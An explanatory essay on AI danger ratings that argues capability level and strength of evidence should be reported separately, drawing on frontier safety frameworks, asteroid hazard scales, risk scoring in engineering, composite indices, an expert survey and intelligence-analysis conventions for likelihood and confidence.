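# Strength of Evidence and Level of Capability as Separate Scores in AI Danger Ratings

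## What is a danger rating, and what two things can it be scoring?

A danger rating is a number, level or label for how dangerous an AI system, risk or incident is, such as "High", "Critical" or "4 out of 5". Companies that build the most capable AI models rate their own models before release and use the ratings to help decide how much protection each model needs. Their published policies for doing this are called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. A rating may score how capable the model is, how strong the evidence for that capability is, or a mixture of the two.

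Two hypothetical models, A and B, are both rated "High" for biological weapons. Over six weeks, virologists tested Model A on 100 versions of a task that a weapon-maker would have to master, finding the faults in a failed laboratory procedure. It solved 60, and a second team that repeated the test got nearly the same result. Model B was tested for two days and made five attempts. It solved three, refused one and gave a garbled answer to the last. Its developer could not tell from this whether Model B had the skill, but rated it "High" because it did not want to release the model without safeguards.

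Model B may be as strong as Model A, much weaker, or stronger. The labels don't show which, so anyone who sees only the labels will assume the two models are equal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real cases like Model B. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A "cannot rule out" finding means that the evidence does not exclude a capability level, which is a weaker claim than that the model has reached it. Treating the model as if it had reached that level is a precautionary designation.

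### Four quantities behind one word

A label such as "High" can reflect how much the model can do, how bad the harm would be, how likely the harm is, and how confident the assessor is in each estimate.

Capability level means how much a system can do in a dangerous field such as biology or cyberattack, whether or not anyone has measured it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". This separates having an ability (competence) from showing it on a given occasion (performance). Model B's refusal was a failure of performance, so the model might still have been able to solve the problem. The garbled answer may be no more informative. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous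 wording and faults in reading the answer among the reasons a model may fail a single test item, and treats such a failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Successes need interpreting too. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are inferences about capability, and that each one presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. Evaluators often present these scores as direct measurements.

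Severity is how much harm an event does or would do. It is easy to confuse with difficulty, which is how hard the harm is to bring about. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, illustrates difficulty with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as money, materials and training, and AI can add missing rungs. A high gate means the harm is hard to bring about, but doesn't indicate how severe it would be. The same model can bring a trained laboratory within reach of a gate while leaving a novice far below it.

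Likelihood is the probability that a stated event happens or that a stated claim is true. Safety standards treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do but cannot measure risk by themselves. Whether anyone builds a weapon with Model A's help depends on how many people want to, what materials they can get and what safeguards stand in their way, none of which is measured by a capability score of 60 out of 100.

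These quantities are easily confused in official documents. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI law, signatories estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as one word, such as "moderate" or "critical". They then judge whether a risk is acceptable using tiers based on model capabilities. A company could therefore use "critical" for a risk estimate in one place and a capability level in another. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reads it, OpenAI's framework has a similar ambiguity. "High" and "Critical" name levels of capability, but the ranking implicitly reflects probability multiplied by severity, with minimal detail on how the company determines either.

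Confidence is the assessor's stated trust in a judgment, and it differs from the probability that an event will happen. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or can estimate a 20 percent chance from so little data that the estimate deserves hardly any trust. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) takes this example from earlier researchers. An assessor might be sure of Model A's skill, fairly sure that an epidemic would be catastrophic, and quite unsure whether anyone will try to start one. Confidence should follow evidence strength, which is how well the available tests and observations support a stated capability level. But a bold assessor and a timid one can look at the same five attempts by Model B and report different confidence.

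Capability is a property of the model, while evidence strength depends on what people have observed about it, so either can change without the other. If Model B's developer runs another 95 attempts, the evidence becomes much stronger but the model stays the same. If the developer instead trains a more capable successor and gives it the same two days and five attempts, capability rises but the evidence is as weak as before. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of leading AI developers, notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. A capability level therefore needs to specify both the model and the tools it used.

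*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) rates AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, on 40 points of sound engineering. It gives each point a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate evidence level, which runs from documentation to independent testing. As a precedent, it cites the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security products, whose seven assurance levels grade the rigour of the evaluation independently of the product's claimed security functions. But the overall AgentStripes level is a merged score that depends on both the ratings and the evidence, so the state of the evidence can change it.

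Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public agents, with language models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence a second time, 27 of the 30 overall levels stayed the same. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. No agent could earn more than two of the seven stripes, because the trial used only code and documentation and the higher levels require evidence from actual runs. A reader who saw "two stripes" without that explanation could easily think the rating reflected the agent's limits rather than the trial's. The scheme grades engineering quality and is unrelated to weapons, and Naik and colleagues have not yet validated its levels.

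### From test to rating

Most AI companies' safety frameworks describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The full process has five steps: threat model, capability threshold, evaluation, judgment and safeguards.

A threat model describes who might cause which harm and by what route. Experts break the route into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages that currently stop most people. For Models A and B, the bottleneck is laboratory troubleshooting. The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of capability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimum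 abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

The next step is evaluation, which can produce evidence of very different quality. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches. Developers can compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe, which takes days. They can test the bottleneck skill itself, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions. Or they can simulate a large part of the threat, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without. Simulations are the most realistic but cost so much that developers may be unable to run one for every model. In any of these tests, success depends partly on elicitation, which means using tools, prompting and training to bring out the most a model can do. Developers often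 keep a version of the model that seldom refuses, for testing only. With such a version, Model B's testers might have had a proper fifth answer.

Someone then has to judge whether the results mean that the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum considers this one of the hardest parts of the work, because it requires judging what test scores imply about the world outside the laboratory. It also advises caution with negative results, which may come from a weak experiment. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. They base it on the model's risk before any safeguards and aim at the upper bound of that risk.

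The rating then determines the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Others restrict or monitor how people use the model. The company assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

Evidence strength is easy to see at the evaluation step, where a result still comes with its number of attempts, its duration and its testers' doubts. It can be lost at the judgment step, where all of this is reduced to one word. Safety margins can obscure it further. The European Commission has signatories apply a margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, including poor elicitation. A company with poor tests should therefore treat a model as dangerous at a lower measured score than a company with good tests would. This is a sensible protection, but it means a model can get the same "dangerous" label either because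 of what it can do or because of how little its testers know.

### Randomness and ignorance

The testers of Model B are uncertain because they lack knowledge. This is called epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, and more information can reduce it. The other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness in the world and remains however well one understands the process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may put the chances at one half in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

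The line between randomness and ignorance depends on how we choose to analyse the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the exact physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so what had looked like randomness would turn out to be ignorance.

The invented tests involve both randomness and ignorance. The randomness arises because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even if we knew Model A's success rate exactly, its next attempt would be uncertain. The ignorance is about the success rate itself. Model A solved 60 of 100 tasks, and a standard calculation (the exact binomial interval, at the 95 percent level) puts its true rate between about 50 and 70 percent. Model B also solved 60 percent, but it had only five tasks,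 so the same calculation gives a range from about 15 to about 95 percent. Even this range understates the ignorance about Model B, because it counts the refusal and the garbled answer as genuine failures.

Some statisticians doubt that the distinction should affect decisions. They argue that if someone has to choose now, only the overall probability matters, wherever the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that people can often postpone a decision or act to learn more. If the release can wait, Model B's developer can do both, because another two weeks of tests would narrow the range a good deal.

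### Where the question arises

Frontier safety frameworks rate models, mostly before any harm has happened. Severity scales rate incidents afterwards, when it may still be unclear how much harm occurred or whether an AI system caused it. Intelligence analysts have separate vocabularies for likelihood and confidence. Cancer, climate and medical bodies have graded the quality of evidence for decades. People in each field have had to choose between a merged score and a two-part rating that reports capability or severity separately from the strength of the evidence.

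The dispute is about what a rating should report. Two people can agree on every fact about Models A and B, and on the safeguards both models need, and still disagree about whether "High" should carry a second mark for evidence. A single score is easier to compare and to add up, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but it can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The two sides do not divide into people who are optimistic about AI and people who are alarmed by it. A sceptic may want the second mark to show how little evidence supports a frightening label, and a worried assessor may want it so that nobody takes two inconclusive days of testing as proof of safety.

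## What goes wrong when one number carries both?

A single number can combine capability and evidence in two ways. Weak evidence lowers a discounting score but raises a precautionary one.

### Discounting and precaution

Suppose a capability scale runs from 1, for a model that would hardly help a weapon-maker, to 5, for a model that could take a novice through the whole job. Assessors get a discounting score by multiplying their estimate of the level by their confidence, from 0 to 1. Model C, another invented system, has had only a few tests. They point to level 5, but the assessors' confidence is 0.4, so Model C scores 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. Model D has had months of tests, which leave no real doubt that it is at level 2, so it also scores 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. Some software vulnerability scores have used a mild version of this method, with a small deduction when nobody has confirmed the flaw.

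A precautionary score is the highest level that the evidence does not rule out. Nobody has ruled out level 5 for Model C, so it scores 5, while Model D scores 2. Model E, which nobody has tested, also scores 5.

| Model | Estimated level | Confidence | Discounting score | Precautionary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, a few tests | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| D, months of tests | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| E, no tests | unknown | 0 | 0 | 5 |

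Readers cannot compare scores from the two schemes, because no formula converts one into the other. Model E has the lowest discounting score and the highest precautionary score. A discounting score of 2.0 could belong to Model C or Model D, whose precautionary scores are 5 and 2. A precautionary score of 5 could belong to Model E, Model C or a model that has certainly reached level 5, with discounting scores of 0, 2.0 and 5.0 respectively. Converting a score would require separate figures for capability level and confidence, which the merged score replaced.

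Both schemes have a reasonable purpose. Discounting keeps a rumour from outranking a well-documented problem, and precaution protects people while testers are still working. Errors arise when people read the score without knowing what went into it, which is probably the usual case. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide to indices that combine many measures into one, such as rankings of countries by competitiveness. It warns that the public and policy-makers generally don't read the notes on method and rely on the summary tables and charts instead.

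### Mild dangers and proven ones

Someone who sees Model C's discounting score of 2.0 will think the model is only mildly dangerous, although the limited evidence points to the top of the scale. If safeguards start at a score of 4, the company will release Model C without them.

Multiplying the capability level by the strength of evidence also counts missing evidence as evidence of safety. Suppose 0.4 means a 40 percent probability that Model C is at level 5. The product, 5 × 0.4 = 2, is the average level only if the other 60 percent is assigned to level zero, which is below the lowest level on the scale. Spreading that 60 percent evenly over levels 1 to 4 instead gives an average of 3.5.

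The OECD describes a similar bias in country indices, where some builders give more weight to variables with reliable data and so penalise whatever is hard to measure. For AI, a set of exam questions is much easier to run than a trial in which novices do laboratory work with a model's help. Under discounting, the dangers that are hardest to test would tend to get the lowest scores.

Giving an untested model a high score as a precaution can lead to the opposite mistake. Readers may take Model E's score of 5 as a finding that the model can guide a novice through the whole job, although nobody has tested it on any task. Readers have made a related mistake with cancer classifications, which rate how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, by treating them as ratings of how dangerous it is.

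Astronomers have met this problem with asteroids. The Torino Scale, as NASA describes it, combines the likelihood and consequences of an impact in a single number from 0 to 10, intended mainly for communicating with the public. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, the paper that introduced it, recommends it for objects whose orbits are so uncertain that a collision "cannot be ruled out". According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, the scale's creator, Richard Binzel, found that warnings of extremely unlikely impacts had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended. Donald Yeomans, who managed the near-Earth object group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that the public saw the space agency predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. Astronomers then rewrote the descriptions of the levels to reflect that further observations usually reduce the risk to zero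 (Rayl, 2005), but they kept the single number.

### False trends

If Model C's developer runs more tests and confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the discounting score doubles from 2.0 to 4.0. The model is the same, but anyone who plots the scores will see what looks like a fast-growing danger. Precautionary scores can produce a false trend in the other direction. If testers rule out level 5 and then level 4 for Model E, its score falls from 5 to 3, and the model appears to be getting safer when only the evidence has changed.

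A combined score can also hide real changes. Suppose a developer rates its current model level 4 with 0.75 confidence, then replaces it with a model rated level 5 with 0.6 confidence. Multiplying level by confidence gives both models a score of 3.0.

The asteroid 2024 YR4, a rock about 60 metres across, reached level 1 on the Torino scale in the last days of 2024. Observatories then reported new positions almost daily until the end of January, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). By 27 January the probability of an impact had passed 1 percent and the rating had reached 3, as *2024 YR4* (2026) recounts. Astronomers have since ruled out a collision with Earth, as *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) notes. The rating changed because astronomers came to know the asteroid's orbit better, while the orbit itself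 stayed much the same.

None of these ratings was a mistake. The Torino Scale combines likelihood and severity and has no separate term for evidence. Based on the observations available in January, the probability of an impact really had gone up. But nearly all the uncertainty about an orbit comes from ignorance rather than chance, so each new observation can change the probability and therefore the rating. The rating rose and fell with what observers knew, but a reader could easily think the asteroid itself had changed.

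### Rankings, averages and products

A ranking by discounting score places Model C, a possible catastrophe, level with Model D, a well-understood minor risk, and their average of 2.0 describes neither model. Averages across companies can be worse. If one company discounts and gives Model C a 2.0, and another takes a precautionary approach and gives Model E a 5, the average is 3.5, which has no meaning under either scheme.

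Part of the trouble is doing arithmetic on ranks. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so the step from level 1 to level 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. An interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, has equal steps. A ratio scale, like weight, also has a true zero. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that adding scores makes sense only if the scale has equal steps, and that multiplying them also requires a true zero.

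Capability levels are usually ordinal, so a ranking by combined score can depend on the arbitrary numbers chosen for them. If a company renumbered its levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their order would be the same, but Model C would score 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 and overtake Model D. Risk matrices, grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating, can have the same weakness.

Wheeler criticizes a number that engineers use to decide which fault to fix first. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect in advance, then multiply the three ratings. The 1,000 possible combinations give only 120 different products. Fifteen combinations score 360, higher than 86 percent of all combinations. One of the fifteen is a safety hazard that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it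 before production. Another is a cosmetic flaw that is just as common but impossible to catch at the design stage. Difficulty of detection, like strength of evidence, concerns what people can find out, though the two are not the same. Multiplying either by severity lets it offset a difference in severity.

Several engineers defended the method in comments under the column. Some said the product was an aid to judgment and nobody should use it without looking at the ratings behind it. One proposed replacing the severity rating with the cost of the failure in dollars and the other ratings with real probabilities, so that the product would be an expected cost. That would fix the arithmetic for severity and likelihood but not for evidence strength, because a cost multiplied by the quality of the tests is not an expected cost or any other familiar quantity.

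When scores are added, a high score on one measure can offset low scores on others, a problem the OECD calls compensability. A country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as a country with four scores of 6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. Rankings also depend on the choice of weights. When the OECD ranked 23 countries on technology using five weighting methods, Norway's position ranged from 5th to 16th.

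Even equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives the same weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the total. In six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, a measure's actual influence often differed greatly from its declared importance.

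The same thing could happen to danger ratings. Suppose a company rates ten models, all at level 4 or 5, with confidence ranging from 0.2 to 1.0. If it discounts each rating by multiplying level by confidence, a higher level can raise the score by at most a quarter, while higher confidence can raise it fivefold. The models it ranked as most dangerous would mostly be the ones it had tested best.

### What to do next, and who gains

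A manager who sees a score of 2.0 cannot tell whether the model needs more testing or more protections. Model C urgently needs more tests, and perhaps temporary safeguards in the meantime, while Model D may need neither. A precautionary score of 5 creates the same problem. A few weeks of testing might lower Model E's score, so building expensive permanent protections first would be wasteful. A model that has certainly reached level 5 does need those protections, and the extra testing would be wasted on it.

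The formula also affects how much reason developers have to test. The OECD makes a similar point about countries, which have more reason to improve in their weakest areas when an index uses a geometric mean than when it uses a simple average. Under discounting, a developer gains from testing less, because lower confidence lowers the danger rating. A level-5 model scores 4.0 when confidence is 0.8, 2.0 when confidence is 0.4, and 0 if the developer never tests it.

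A precautionary rule gives developers a better incentive at first. An untested model scores 5, so a developer that wants a lower score has to test. But that incentive ends once tests seem to rule out the level at which safeguards start. Suppose safeguards start at level 4, and a quick round of tests seems to rule out levels 4 and 5. The model now scores 3. Further tests might confirm this score, or they might show that the model can reach level 4 with better tools, so the developer has nothing to gain from running them. The developer may even gain from poor elicitation, because a model that fails for lack of good tools gets the same score as a model that cannot do the task.

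This incentive follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that any company acts on it. A developer may keep testing anyway because it worries about lawsuits or regulators, or because it thinks testing is right.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, handled uncertainty more carefully than either scheme does, but their summary scores still omit some of it. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, from cyberattacks to unemployment. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

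For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (level 1) to catastrophic (level 5, for example more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues chose this format because asking for a single level "collapses experts' uncertainty about outcomes".

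The study reports both the full spread of expert ratings and a mean out of 5. Assuming nothing changes, experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a mean rating of 3.49 and false or misleading information 3.44. Anyone who saw only the means would think the two risks were almost equal. Yet the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm and false or misleading information 12.8 percent. The 95 percent intervals, 16.9 to 26.4 and 8.9 to 18.1, overlap slightly, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

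A mean can hide far larger differences, because the levels are ordinal. An expert who is certain of level 3 expects a financial loss of at most $100 million. An expert who splits the points evenly between level 1 and level 5 has the same mean of 3.0 but expects a loss of at least $50 billion.

Neither the probabilities nor the means show how strong the evidence is. An expert could reach 20 percent from years of cybercrime records or from a thought experiment, and the survey would record the same answer. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also found more disagreement about risks without a track record, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. Disagreement may be a sign of weak evidence, but it is an unreliable one, because people can also agree when they have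 little evidence.

The ratings for one risk, AI welfare, clearly mixed in something other than severity. This is the risk that AI systems could be sentient and people could mistreat them. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, but none directly included harm to an AI system, so Saeri and colleagues asked experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing rather than a judgment of the risk's importance. A low rating could therefore mean that the expert thought the risk was small or didn't know how to answer. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. The experts' comments about the framing don't apply to the other 23 risks.

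One expert was more than 99.999 percent sure that AI welfare would turn out not to be a problem, but thought that otherwise it might involve suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. On the five-level scale, that view gives a mean of at most 1.00004, almost the same as the score of 1 from an expert who saw no danger.

### When one number does no harm

A merged score gives a sound ranking when the evidence is equally strong for every case compared. If one team puts five models through the same tests and has a confidence of 0.5 in each result, discounting halves every level and leaves the order unchanged. But the halved scores are too low to compare with a fixed threshold, since a level-4 model scores only 2.0. Precautionary scores also keep the order if the tests always leave the same margin of doubt, except at the top of the scale, where a margin of one level gives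 models at levels 4 and 5 the same score of 5. A company can arrange equal testing within one round, but this would be hard across companies or years because tests and tools change.

One number may also be enough for someone whose job doesn't depend on the evidence behind it. An engineer who has to lock down every model rated 5 doesn't need to know whether the rating reflects proven capability or precaution, but whoever decides when to lift the restrictions does.

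The OECD lists ease of interpretation and public accountability among the advantages of a single index, and quotes supporters who value a bottom line because it attracts the attention of the media and policy-makers. It considers such an index defensible, even without an objective way to set the weights, if the whole process is transparent. The index should also be easy to break down into its underlying measures. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommends that astronomers always report the date of the close approach with the score.

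Wheeler would keep the three ratings but not multiply them. Engineers would rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and write the ratings side by side, so that 5, 2 and 4 become 524. Each of the 125 combinations then has its own code, and sorting the codes puts the most severe faults first. A reader of the column who used a longer scale asked whether 811 was really a higher risk than 799. Sorting ranks it higher because severity takes priority over the other two ratings. An engineer who doubts that order can see all three ratings for each fault and argue for a different order, which would be impossible with only the products, 8 and 567.

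## How do intelligence analysts keep likelihood and confidence apart, and does it work?

US intelligence analysts are supposed to state separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in that estimate. British analysts do much the same, and since around the Second World War military officers have graded sources separately from the information they supply. A danger rating could include a similar confidence level as a second mark. Intelligence agencies have used such marks long enough for the weaknesses to be well known.

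### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US officials warned in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all approved the same wording.

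Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* and proposed a remedy. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed 11 expressions and attached odds to each, but decided that intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five steps between certainty and impossibility. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. The other three were "chances about even" (50 percent), "probably not" (30 percent) and "almost certainly not" (7 percent).

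The table covers only likelihood, not the strength of the evidence behind a judgment, as one of Kent's own examples shows. An officer describing aerial photographs reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, because every aircraft on it is military and the buildings look like those at known bases. He adds that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways. He has almost no evidence for this and is relying on the logic of the situation. Both words come from the same scale, so a reader can't tell from "probably" that the second judgment is close to guesswork.

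Kent did make one provision for missing evidence. He reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers who saw the word would know that there was no estimate, which is different from a low estimate.

"Cannot rule out" means something different in intelligence reports than in AI developers' findings. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, explained that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention. An AI developer that says it cannot rule out that a model would help a novice build a weapon isn't implying that this is unlikely. An official used to intelligence reports could therefore take the developer's warning as reassurance.

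Kent also noticed a version of the discounting problem in the phrase "we believe it likely that", which analysts liked to use. His list of synonyms put both "we believe" and "likely" at about 75 percent, so a reader who took both literally would multiply them and get 56 percent. Kent thought writers almost never meant this and had added "we believe" out of modesty. He wanted "likely" alone to express the odds.

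Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought that fixed odds gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but interest in numerical odds returned in the 1970s. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency tried rating likelihood and confidence separately, according to NIU (2024), a review by the US government's National Intelligence University. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped the scheme.

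### Two scales and a rule about sentences

The modern rules grew out of a failure in October 2002, when analysts judged with "high confidence" in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. After the 2003 invasion, searchers failed to find the weapons. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) points out that "high confidence" could have meant either that the claim was 90 percent likely to be true, or that it was about 60 percent likely and most analysts agreed with it. Hardly anyone asked at the time which the analysts meant. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

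In 2004 Congress required intelligence agencies to check whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties likelihood terms to percentages. The British government has a similar seven-step list, the probability yardstick.

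| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | 55–75% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
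| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

The two lists differ in small ways that could confuse allies who share reports. An American analyst can call a 40 percent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. The British list also leaves gaps between its ranges.

Confidence has its own terms. Under Directive 203 an analyst's confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but doesn't define the levels. The National Intelligence Council has published definitions of its own:

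- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

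British analysts can likewise attach a separate confidence rating of low, moderate or high.

Directive 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may write, "A coup this year is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." The analyst may not write, "We have low confidence that a coup is likely," which a reader could easily take to mean that a coup is unlikely. The rule came from complaints by senior officials that such sentences were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in the President's daily briefing and the Council's reports, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to all the agencies.

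Under another of the directive's standards, analysts should explain how new information or different reasoning led to a change in a major judgment. An AI company that did the same would have to disclose whether a model's rating rose because the model could do more or because testing had improved. This would help with the false trends that merged scores produce.

### Grading the source and the story

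The Admiralty code rates single reports, before analysts form a judgment from them. Admiral John Godfrey, Britain's director of naval intelligence, reportedly devised it around the time of the Second World War. An officer gives the source a letter for reliability and the information a number for credibility.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
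| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

A confirmed report from a source with a mixed record is rated C1, and a contradictory story from a known liar is rated E5. The code also has separate marks for ignorance, which discounting and precautionary scores lack. If an informant is untested and nobody can check the story, the rating is F6.

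The separation is imperfect, because a 1 describes the evidence (other sources have confirmed the report), while 2 to 5 describe how likely the report is to be true. Kent objected to the scale's use of "possibly true" as a middle grade, because he wanted to keep "possible" for cases where no odds are given.

People may not use the two grades independently. In early studies, Baker and colleagues (1968) and Samet (1975) found that raters who gave a source a good letter usually gave its information a good number too. Some of this is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often. But if officers nearly always pair B with 2 and C with 3, the second grade adds almost nothing to the first. The code is most useful when the two grades differ, as with a surprising claim from an excellent source.

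### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, draw on published accounts of a meeting where Obama asked his advisers for the odds. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 percent. Morell, then a senior CIA official, said 60 percent. Most people said about 80 percent, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the chances were about 50-50.

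The advisers unintentionally mixed likelihood and confidence in their figures. Morell explained that they all had the same intelligence and that their figures differed because of past experience. He had worked on the Iraq estimates and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. The counterterrorism officers had recently had a run of successes and trusted their methods. Morell's 60 percent therefore reflected partly what he thought about the compound and partly how far he thought anyone should trust such estimates.

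Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama's 50-50 figure was too low given what he had heard. Treating the four estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent as equally credible gives an average of 69 percent. The lowest came from a "Red Team" of analysts told to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. Dropping it would raise the average to 78 percent. In an interview published by the public radio station WUSF (2014), Friedman said the 50-50 verdict gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. He would have given the President one likelihood, a weighted average of the advisers' views, and then a clear statement of how much confidence they had in it.

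Bin Laden was in the compound, but this doesn't show that the 95 percent estimate was the best one, since events with a 40 percent chance often happen. Averaging estimates can also mislead when analysts have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance of a war at 5 percent. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40 percent. A decision-maker who averages the two gets 35 percent, but either analyst would probably have gone above 40 after seeing both pieces of evidence. The same could happen if two laboratories found different warning signs in an AI model and someone averaged their ratings.

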